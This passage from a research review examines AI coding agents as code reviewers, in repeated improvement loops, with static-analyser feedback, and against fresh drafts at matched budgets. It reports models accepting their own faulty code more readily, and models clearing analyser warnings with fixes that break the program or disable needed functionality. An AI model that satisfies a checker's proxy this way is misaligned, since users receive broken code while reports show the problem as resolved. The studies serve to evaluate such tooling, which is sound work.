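| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
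| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the models accepted most of the faulty code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected correct code almost as often as faulty code. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strict reviewers' verdicts on the pairs depended little on the fault. By a rough calculation from the rates in the table, GPT-6 Astra gave both programs in a pair the same verdict about 84% of the time. It judged both programs correctly in 8.6% of pairs and both incorrectly in about 7.4%. Its verdict probably depended more on the request, or on features the two programs shared, than on whether the code worked.

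Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, and when it gave the two changes in a pair different verdicts, it was usually right. It would still be a poor gatekeeper for a programmer that seldom fails. At these rates, if 90 of 100 changes were correct, it would reject about seven correct changes and two faulty ones, so about three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

These results are much worse than Mahmud's for circuit modules, where most reviewers missed very few bugs. Part of the difference is that each faulty change in this experiment had already passed its author's own checks, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. Reviewers of unchecked first drafts should do better, as Claude did with Codex's contest solutions. But many coding agents now test their work before submitting it, and this experiment is more realistic for a second agent reviewing such work.

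### Information the reviewer doesn't have

The reviewers still made errors when they ran tests. In 94% to 98% of the reviews, they wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, and counting only these reviews changed no error rate by more than two points. Self-written tests probably have the same weakness here as in a repair loop, because the reviewer may not know the right answer.

Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write tests from the written request alone. The developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these sets of tests, depending on the model. The models had either misunderstood the request or filled in details that it left open.

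Sometimes the request itself was incomplete. The researchers had language models classify all 4,787 failures from the agents' first attempts. The models classified 795 of them, about one in six, as cases where the hidden test was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. No reviewer could find such a fault by comparing the code with the request. These classifications are only indicative, because in an earlier check two models gave the same failure the same label just 55% of the time.

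Other faults involved earlier requests. In one series, request 8 was for three decorators (Python markers that change how a function behaves), each of which had to work when used alone. Request 9 required them to work together and didn't mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 found from the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its new version met request 9 but broke two of the tests from request 8.

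A reviewer that knew only request 9 would have had little reason to object. This kind of fault was common. In 38.5% of the cases where a series first went wrong, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke. Giving the reviewer the earlier requests and their tests would be a sensible remedy, and might help more than adding another reviewer that also lacks them.

The experiment measures success by fixed tests, which may differ from what a user wanted. The user's intent was also clearer than it often is in practice, because the researchers had three models check every request against its hidden tests and rewrote the ones that seemed incomplete.

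### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers add the most when they miss different errors. In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96. They found 85, probably because some errors were hard for both models.

Using the same model twice gave even less variety. Two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. A fresh Claude session and one that continued the original conversation shared 60%, so there was no sign that a new conversation changed which errors Claude found. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so a second model may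 add less variety as models improve.

When two coding agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment both failed somewhere in a series of requests, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with an expected 5.4% if their failures had been unrelated. Difficult or badly written requests would produce this pattern even if the models reasoned differently. Either way, this is a problem for someone choosing a reviewer, because the second model is most likely to fail where the first one did.

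Models were also more lenient toward their own code, even though nothing identified the author. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty changes, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty changes and 75% of other models'. A model that makes an assumption while writing code will probably accept the same assumption when it reviews the code. Using a different model as the reviewer reduces this leniency, but the GPT reviewers also rejected far more correct changes when another model had written them.

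### What an outside check adds

A reviewer with new evidence can help even if it says very little. Cuadron and Gupta used the hidden tests as a perfect reviewer that could report only that verification had failed. After each failed request, the agent received this message and had one round to repair the code. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. However, the share of series in which something that had worked later broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

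More specific feedback was more useful. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its faults in one round when told only that verification had failed, and 46% when the message also named the failing tests. With only the basic failure message, it took about three rounds to reach 46%. The researchers estimated that each test run cost about a tenth of a cent in computing time, not counting the work of writing the tests.

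They also measured the damage from false alarms on 100 series, using GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The simulated reviewer caught every real failure but rejected some correct work at random.

| Programmer agent | No reviewer | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

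Occasional false alarms did little harm. The code still worked after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. But each needless round typically took six to eight model calls, and when the reviewer rejected half of the correct work, these rounds used about a third of all calls. At that rejection rate, most of the benefit was gone, because even a small risk of breaking the code adds up over 20 requests.

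The strict GPT reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code and missed at least 40% of the faults, whereas the simulated reviewer missed none. If they replaced it in the same loop, they would probably add little or nothing to completion while using about as many extra calls.

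## Repeated requests to improve code that already works

A program that passes its tests can still be slow, untidy or insecure, so users and tools often ask a model to keep working on it. In an open-ended loop, the user asks for "better" code and can keep asking indefinitely, because the request doesn't define when the code is good enough. In a targeted loop, a tool runs an analyser on the code, returns the findings to the model, and stops when no findings remain. That stopping point is useful only if the findings match real problems.

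### Ten rounds of open-ended improvement

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested what happens to secure code over ten rounds of requested improvements. The researchers started with ten C and Java programs for sensitive jobs such as checking login tokens, storing passwords and building database queries. Analysers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request: to make the code faster, to add features, to make it more secure, or to "make this code better". Each round started from the previous version, and nobody corrected the code in between. The researchers checked all 400 versions with analysers and by hand.

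The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. These counts are easier to interpret than the paper's better-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. That figure appears only in the abstract, and it can't be relative to the starting programs, which had no known vulnerabilities.

The damage often began with a change that looked like tidying. In one database program, the model simplified the queries in round two and dropped the parameters that kept user input separate from the query's commands. By round four the program built queries by joining strings, and by round ten it had several places where an attacker could insert commands. In another program, the model removed bounds checks on a block of memory when asked to make the code faster.

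Security improved in 27% of the rounds that asked for it, mostly in the first three. In those rounds the model added input validation, error handling and similar protections. Later rounds usually cancelled the gains. The model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, added layers of encryption that didn't fit together properly, or used outdated methods.

Vulnerabilities also rose with complexity (a correlation of 0.64). On average, a 10% increase in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities. A new feature can add both at once, so this doesn't prove that complexity caused the vulnerabilities, but a sudden jump in complexity is a warning sign that is easy to measure.

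Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on 24 Python and Java programs, each with its own tests. The model revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, an analyser reported more vulnerabilities after the tenth round than at the start. The table compares the two studies.

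| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues (critical ones in brackets) | Chains that got worse in the study by Chen, Bian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Make it faster | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Improve it, with no stated goal | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

Feature requests did the most damage overall in both studies, and security requests did the least. Features are a slightly unfair test of "improvement", since new functions give attackers more to attack even when a careful programmer writes them. The exact percentages in the last column are doubtful because the design implies 24 chains for each kind of request, and none of the four rates matches a whole number of chains out of 24. The general pattern is more believable because two separate experiments found it.

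### How code drifts from its specification

Chen, Bian and colleagues attribute the damage to "specification drift". A request for speed specifies one goal, but the program has many other requirements, some of which exist only in the code. For example, a function that validates user input may have no test and no mention in the request, so a model asked to simplify the program may delete it as clutter. The next round then starts from code without the function, and nothing in the loop indicates that it was ever there.

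Small risks add up over repeated rounds. If each round had a 3% chance of removing a particular safeguard and later rounds never restored it, the safeguard would be gone after ten rounds about 26% of the time.

The researchers' remedy is to turn the unstated requirements into conditions that every revision has to meet. Before each round, an agent searches the code for protections, which the paper calls anchors. It looks for functions with names like "validate" or "sanitize", for checks between user input and a sensitive operation, and for known safe patterns such as queries with parameters. A second agent writes the revision with the list of anchors in its prompt. The system then accepts the revision only if it meets four conditions:

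- the tests pass;
- the analyser reports no new vulnerabilities;
- the change stays within a size limit;
- the most important anchors are still in place.

If the revision fails, the system describes the failure to the writer and prompts it to try again. After too many failures, the system reverts to the last accepted version. Another agent turns the failures into short rules for later rounds, such as not deleting functions whose names contain "validate".

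Chen, Bian and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano, a small model from 2025, to compare this system with simpler protections. They had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after the ten rounds to look for damage the analyser missed.

| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities, according to the analyser | Chains with more security weaknesses, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
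| Security instructions in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject revisions that fail the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject revisions with new analyser findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and analyser together | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

The analyser's own count is zero for those systems because they reject any revision that adds a finding. The reviewer's column is more informative. One revision deleted a validation function, another replaced an error handler with an empty one, and a third added an administrator shortcut around the permission check. The analyser reported none of these changes because its rules detect dangerous code, not missing protection.

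The researchers argue that checking with the analyser alone made matters worse, perhaps because a clean report encouraged the model to attempt larger rewrites. Their data don't support that explanation, since the model changed about 71,300 lines across all the chains with the analyser check and 72,000 without it. It is also uncertain whether the analyser did any harm. With it, 20 of 96 chains got worse, compared with 12 without any protection, and that difference could be due to chance. The drop from 12 chains to two with the full system is harder to attribute to chance.

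With this protection, the full system completed only 77% of the requested changes, and every rejected attempt used additional model calls. That is probably a good trade for code that handles passwords or payments, but it may not be for an internal script. A cheaper way to protect important safeguards is to write a test for each one before the first round, so that deleting the safeguard makes a test fail.

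### Agents that keep extending their own code

Users also return to working code to add to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how code quality changes when an agent has to build on its own earlier work. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. At each step the agent starts a new conversation and sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not the tests.

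The researchers define two measures of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Here CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branches in the function plus one, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a CC of 2 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 80, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71.

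Fifteen models worked through the problems. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, while its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared function would have been enough. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

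Erosion averaged 0.34 in code from 473 human-run Python repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human code and 0.44 in the agents'. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects. Per step, it rose about five times as fast in the agents' code, but this comparison is rough because each benchmark step adds a whole feature to a new program, while a change in a repository's history may be a few lines in an established one.

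The obvious remedy is to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed wordy and over-engineered habits to avoid.

| Model | Prompt | Steps that passed every test | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Quality | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
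| GPT-5.4 | Quality | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quality | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

The prompt produced much cleaner code from the start, but the code then generally declined at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first step and the last. With GPT-5.5, the share of steps that passed every test was more than a third lower than with the plain prompt. The real difference may be smaller, because the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run.

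The practical importance of this decline is less clear. Across the benchmark, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next step passed its tests (−0.02) and only a weak one with that step's cost (0.17). Line count predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). The benchmark's problems have three to eight steps, which may be too few for tangled code to cause failures. But on this evidence, a team that wants to keep the cost of later work down has more reason to limit the size of its programs than to lower their erosion scores.

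### How an analyser loop works

A targeted loop avoids the vagueness of "make it better" by giving the model specific findings. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, built one with GPT-4o for 470 Python tasks. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program. The loop runs the available tests and two analysers, Bandit for security and Pylint for style and likely errors.
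2. Each finding adds penalty points to the program, between 10 and 30 for a security problem and 3 for anything else.
3. The loop selects some of the findings, giving priority to those with the most points, and inserts a description of each one next to the relevant line.
4. The model returns a complete revised program.
5. The loop runs the tests and analysers again. A program that passes its tests always beats one that fails. Otherwise the version with fewer points wins, and the revision wins a tie.
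6. The process repeats until there are no findings left or the loop reaches ten rounds.

Systems run the analyser at different stages. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a system for Java that runs its analyser only after separate loops have dealt with compiler errors and failed tests. This order avoids tidying code that doesn't run, but the tests should be run again afterwards in case the tidying broke something.

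When Blyth and colleagues' loop returned five findings per round, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 44.6% to 14.9%, and the share with a readability finding fell from 85.8% to 11.4%. Returning one finding at a time was worse on nearly every measure and left 32.6% of programs with a readability finding. A tool should therefore send findings in batches, which also avoids rereading the program for each finding.

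The pass rate rose from 37.2% to 47.5%, but the prompts also included error messages from failed tests, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the analysers. More than half of the final programs still failed their tests, including some that the loop had cleaned up. About 5% of the proposed revisions contained more security problems than the version before.

### Why removing findings need not make code better

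In the example Blyth and colleagues use to explain their prompt, GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warned that it inserted the table's name directly into the query. The model replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard protection against injected commands. But SQLite, the database in the example, accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new query would fail every time. The warning is gone, and the researchers count the finding as resolved.

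Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how often code with fewer analyser findings was also more secure. They tested four ways of giving the findings to three models, and used separate checks to test whether the resulting code worked and was secure. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the answers, all 12 combinations of method and model produced significantly more working programs with no findings, but only two produced significantly more programs that worked and were secure.

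A language model assessed security on those tasks, and two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, so the assessment may have missed some smaller gains. Even so, an analyser that guides a loop is clearly a poor measure of what the loop achieved.

Part of the explanation is that analysers miss most weaknesses. On another benchmark, they flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a loop that fixed every finding would have left the rest unchanged. Analysers also raise many false alarms. On the tasks chosen to suit them, 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure, according to the judge.

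Models often act on false alarms that a programmer could ignore. Some of the tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, a sealed environment for running software. An analyser flags the setting that allows this as risky, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were instructed to put the task first. One repair loop reduced DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working servers from 65.9% to 2.4%. No attacks on the servers succeeded afterwards, mostly because they couldn't reach them.

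Results were better for findings with a simple local fix, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one. When the fix meant restructuring the program, the stronger model often managed it and the weaker ones often broke the code. For example, one rule flags the use of a Python function that runs text as code. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any program that had worked, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23. Lunghi and colleagues therefore advise removing findings that conflict with the task before the model sees them. They also suggest letting the model keep flagged code if it can justify that code from the specification.

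The loop uses many tokens to pass the analyser's findings to the model. With DeepSeek, the best analyser loop raised the share of programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 66.2%, but used 9.8 times as many output tokens as a single draft. Interrupting the model as soon as it wrote a flagged line, and having it continue from there with the warning in its prompt, reached 64.4% with 1.7 times as many tokens as a single draft. Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, reached 63.5% with 18.3 times as many. Much of the gain was therefore possible without the analyser or without repeated rounds.

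### Whether current models still do this

Kadam ran an analyser loop similar to Blyth's on Claude Opus 5.5. On one set of Python tasks, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 42.7% to 13.8%. On two other benchmarks, which test security by running the code, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by 3 and 5 points, both within the margin of error. Maintainability findings also fell by more than half, but the average complexity of a function did not change. Even with a better model, the loop evidently still reduces findings more than it improves the code. Kadam also compared the loop with fresh drafts at the same budget, and the result was even less favourable to the loop.

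Chen, Bian and colleagues also ran their ten rounds on three models newer than GPT-4o, this time counting only serious vulnerabilities. The analyser detected more of them after the last round than at the start in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number per program rose slightly for GPT-5-Nano, stayed level for Claude and fell for DeepSeek. These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes minor findings.

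The reviewer model's results were less reassuring for reliability, which covers faults such as unfinished functions and files left open. After ten rounds, it found more of these problems in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains, depending on the coding model. The average number rose clearly only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so with the other two models many programs must have improved while others got worse. An open-ended request may therefore make any single program more or less reliable, even where the average barely changes.

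Newer models write less tangled code when they extend their own programs, but not in every family. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, average erosion, a measure of how tangled the code is, fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. Kadam later ran the same benchmark on thirteen models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that the models that solved more tasks in real repositories had much lower erosion (a correlation of −0.97). The group ranged from small open models to the strongest commercial ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A model with lower erosion may also still make its code more tangled with every request, just from a lower starting level.

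## Spending the same budget on fresh drafts or a better model

A review loop's last version can beat its first draft even if the feedback is useless, because the extra calls give the model more chances to succeed by luck. If each draft passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each draft had an independent 50% chance of being correct, at least one of four drafts would be correct 94% of the time. Real gains are smaller because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One draft still solves 50% on average, but at least one of four drafts is correct for about 67% of problems. A repair loop that used four calls and reached 65% would seem to add 15 points over a single draft, but four fresh drafts would have done slightly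 better.

### A placebo test of repair

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt, using a control like the placebo in a drug trial. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries for each failure. In one version, the model received just the task again. In the other three, it also received its failed program with either only a notice that the program was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault in writing first.

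| Model size (parameters) | First draft | Fresh drafts | Failed program and bare notice | Failed program and test results | Test results and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model gained 12.2 points with test feedback but 18.3 with fresh drafts, so its before-and-after improvement isn't evidence that the feedback helped. Adding test results to the bare notice made no measurable difference at any model size. For the largest model, the four kinds of retry did not differ significantly.

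Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh drafts. Adding solved examples of other tasks to the prompt did no measurable harm, so prompt length is probably not the cause. Fresh drafts also used about 10% to 51% fewer output tokens than repair with test results.

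These models are very small by current standards, and the penalty shrank as first drafts improved. Across six setups from two model families, showing the failed program with only a notice that it had failed lowered the score by 13.8 points for the model with the worst first drafts and by 1.9 points for the one with the best. This is consistent with Arimbur's comparison, in which repair did slightly better than fresh drafts for two of the more capable models.

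*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) ran a similar test on larger models but limited repairs to the lines that the failing tests pointed to. According to *Fresh Beats Focused* (2026), a blog post about the study, complete fresh solutions still did clearly better than these repairs and used a fraction of the tokens.

### Choosing among the drafts

For a maths problem, best-of-n can keep the most common answer. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so for code best-of-n depends on tests to select a draft and, if several pass, on a ranking program to choose among them.

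Verma's experiment had a complete set of tests, which made it easy to pick out a correct draft. A team with only two or three example tests may generate a correct program but choose an incorrect one. Weak tests are a problem for repair loops too.

### The first matched comparison

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh drafts on equal budgets, unlike most papers. It tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 harder problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest questions. The model wrote several initial programs, ran them against all the tests, explained each failure and wrote one or more repairs.

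Generating n initial programs and r repairs of each gives up to n + nr programs, so the researchers compared repair with n + nr independent drafts. A problem counted as solved if any program passed. Counting programs favours repair because it leaves out the tokens used for written explanations, but a second analysis based on tokens showed the same overall trends.

Whether repair beat fresh drafts depended on how the budget was divided. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 fresh drafts. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had a rate 3% lower than 22 fresh drafts. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to a solution to fix.

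At its best setting, repair with GPT-4 beat fresh drafts on APPS by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs, although its gain on contest-level problems reached 34%. At small budgets, repair often tied or lost. This is a problem for the usual coding tool, which writes one draft and repairs it a few times.

Better feedback made repair more effective. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, the resulting repairs beat both GPT-3.5's own repairs and its fresh drafts at every budget. But the budget was measured in number of programs, which leaves out the higher cost of GPT-4's explanations. A buyer with access to GPT-4 could also have had it write the program, an approach that was cheaper in the Claude and Codex experiment.

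The researchers also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, and collected two explanations per program. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. On contest-level problems, the rates were 14.7% with the human explanations and 3.7% with GPT-4's. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 written by people.

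GPT-4 could therefore often write a fix once it had the right diagnosis. Nobody recorded how long the participants took, so the experiment can't show whether their help was worth paying for. The models are also long out of date, and current ones presumably diagnose their own errors better.

### Repair or start again

Olausson and colleagues fixed the number of drafts and repairs in advance. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, used the results so far to choose the next call. A system can exploit by repairing the draft that passes the most tests, or explore by repairing a neglected draft or writing a new one. Mathematicians call this choice a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

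The researchers' algorithm, REx, records two numbers for each program: the share of tests it passes, h, and the number of failed attempts to repair it, N. Before each call, REx draws a random number for every program from the distribution

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N)

and repairs the program with the highest draw. C determines how much weight the test results carry. The average of this distribution is (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N), so a program's chances rise with the tests it passes and fall with each failed repair. (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, which doesn't match the distribution.)

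With C set to 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average of 0.77, which falls to 0.53 after ten failed repairs. A program that passes none starts at 0.05. REx treats a fresh draft as a repair of an empty program, whose average starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.17 after four unsuccessful drafts. It therefore tends to write a few drafts, concentrate on repairing the most promising one, and move to others if the repairs keep failing.

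REx needed about half as many GPT-4 calls as the best competing method on hard contest problems. It needed half to a fifth as many on a software verification task, but no fewer on introductory problems. The main baselines were fixed schedules for repair, so these results don't show how repair compares with fresh drafts alone.

With up to 300 calls per problem, REx solved only modestly more problems than competing methods. Tang and colleagues expect progress on the hardest problems to come more from better models than from better search.

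The share of tests passed can also mislead, because one wrong character can make every test fail and a program with the wrong approach may pass most of them. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) therefore trains its system, CodeTriage, to choose which repairs to pursue based on the content of the proposed edit as well as the state of the program. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model that sees its earlier attempts already behaves roughly like REx's sampling rule. If so, the near-copies in Verma's experiment suggest that small models approximate that rule poorly.

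### A matched test on current models

Kadam's re-test is the broadest comparison on current models. Its main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. Each technique had a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, including calls by critics and reviewers. Kadam ran every configuration three times, and the whole re-test cost about $70,000.

Three of the techniques were loops: Self-Refine, a reviewer agent and an analyser loop. The analyser loop returned up to three findings per round. The reviewer agent worked like Self-Refine, except that the criticism came from a separate context with a list of criteria. Self-Refine and the reviewer agent need two calls per round, so a budget of four calls allows only one full round after the draft. None of the three loops sent failing tests back to the writer, so the experiment doesn't test repair loops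 that use execution feedback.

The other techniques were an instruction to write good code, a plan before coding, retrieved examples, and three kinds of extra training for the Gemma models. The first three need only one call, so any larger budget went to generating several drafts. Best-of-n discarded drafts that failed the example tests in the prompt and kept the one with the lowest weighted total of analyser findings.

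With four calls, the reviewer agent was clearly better than a single draft in 15 of 16 maintainability results and 7 of 16 security results. Self-Refine was clearly better in 8 maintainability results and 7 security results. Neither was clearly worse in any. Most of this advantage disappeared when they were compared with four fresh drafts.

The table compares each technique with best-of-4 on four measures that the best-of-4 ranker did not use: code complexity, a model judge's rating of maintainability, and two benchmarks that require code to be both correct and secure. Each technique was tested on four models, giving 16 results. The last column is the difference in human ratings on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

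| Technique | Clearly better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Clearly worse | Human rating relative to best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 | −0.19 |
| Plan before coding | 3 | 5 | 8 | −0.08 |
| Retrieved examples | 3 | 9 | 4 | −0.06 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 7 | 8 | −0.16 |
| Reviewer agent | 3 | 9 | 4 | −0.04 |
| Analyser loop | 1 | 10 | 5 | −0.14 |

The reviewer agent came closest to best-of-4, and the human raters saw no clear difference for any technique. These results give little reason to build a more complicated system, though they don't show that fresh drafts produce better code. Even with 8 or 16 calls, Self-Refine and the reviewer agent still left at least as many maintainability issues per thousand lines as best-of-n, within the margin of error.

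The analyser loop again left the fewest issues as counted by the analysers it used for feedback. On Claude Opus 5.5, it left 7.8 maintainability issues per thousand lines, compared with 15.3 for best-of-4 and 21.4 for a single draft. But the model judge rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points below best-of-4 on all four models. The judge rated the loop's code above a single draft on three of the four, so the loop probably didn't make the code worse.

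Kadam's wider comparison covered 66 published techniques, all on Gemma 4 31B. On their main targets, one technique was clearly better than best-of-n, 22 were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. The one win could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce about two.

### Whole repositories

Most of those tasks ask for a single function, but DeepSWE's repository tasks are closer to how people use coding agents. On DeepSWE, a budget of four meant four complete agent runs. The loops gave feedback between runs, and best-of-4 chose among separate runs using the repository's visible tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with averages calculated from the published results for all thirteen models.

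| Model | One run | Self-Refine | Reviewer agent | Analyser loop | Best-of-4 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 66.2% | 71.9% | ±6.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 73.6% | 79.9% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 71.2% | 80.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 62.6% | 70.7% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.0% | 19.1% | 17.9% | 18.6% | 19.7% | ±5.7 |
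| Gemma 4 31B | 15.5% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 15.5% | ±5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 10.2% | ±4.5 |
| Average of all 13 models | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 56.4% | – |

Kadam's main results give margins for only four models, and most of the differences for these models are well within those margins. The exceptions are all on Claude Opus 5.5, where Self-Refine, the analyser loop and two other techniques did worse than a single run. Self-Refine's loss of 6.69 points barely exceeded the margin of 6.66.

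Self-Refine scored below best-of-4 on 12 of the 13 models, by about two points on average. The pattern is fairly consistent, but all the models attempted the same tasks, so the 13 results aren't independent. The reviewer agent and best-of-4 were practically tied.

Best-of-4 averaged only 0.8 points more than a single run, at about four times the cost. It made no clear difference on the new contest problems either. On these benchmarks, a buyer who cares only about correctness may have done best not to spend the extra money.

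### How far to trust the comparison

Although the budgets were matched, the loops often stopped early and used about 60% of their calls on average, so a loop with a budget of four typically made two or three. Some of best-of-n's advantage may come from making more calls. Calls also differ in length, and Kadam did not publish a comparison at equal numbers of tokens.

The analyser counts favour best-of-n because its ranker selects on similar findings, so the independent measures deserve more weight. In one of those measures, Claude Opus 5.5 was both the main judge and one of the models being compared, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave broadly the same results.

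Kadam, the only author, works for Cerby, which paid for the study. The other human raters were Kadam's colleagues, though the raters didn't know which technique had produced the code. An independent replication would still be useful, preferably one that includes repair from failing tests.

### Why more drafts can lower correctness

Both Gemma models scored lower on HumanEval+ when best-of-n chose among more drafts. With four drafts, the 31B model's score fell from 96.1% to 94.0%, and the 26B model's fell from 89.2% to 86.4%. Those drops are within the margin of error, but research on imperfect tests suggests why sampling more drafts can help less than expected.

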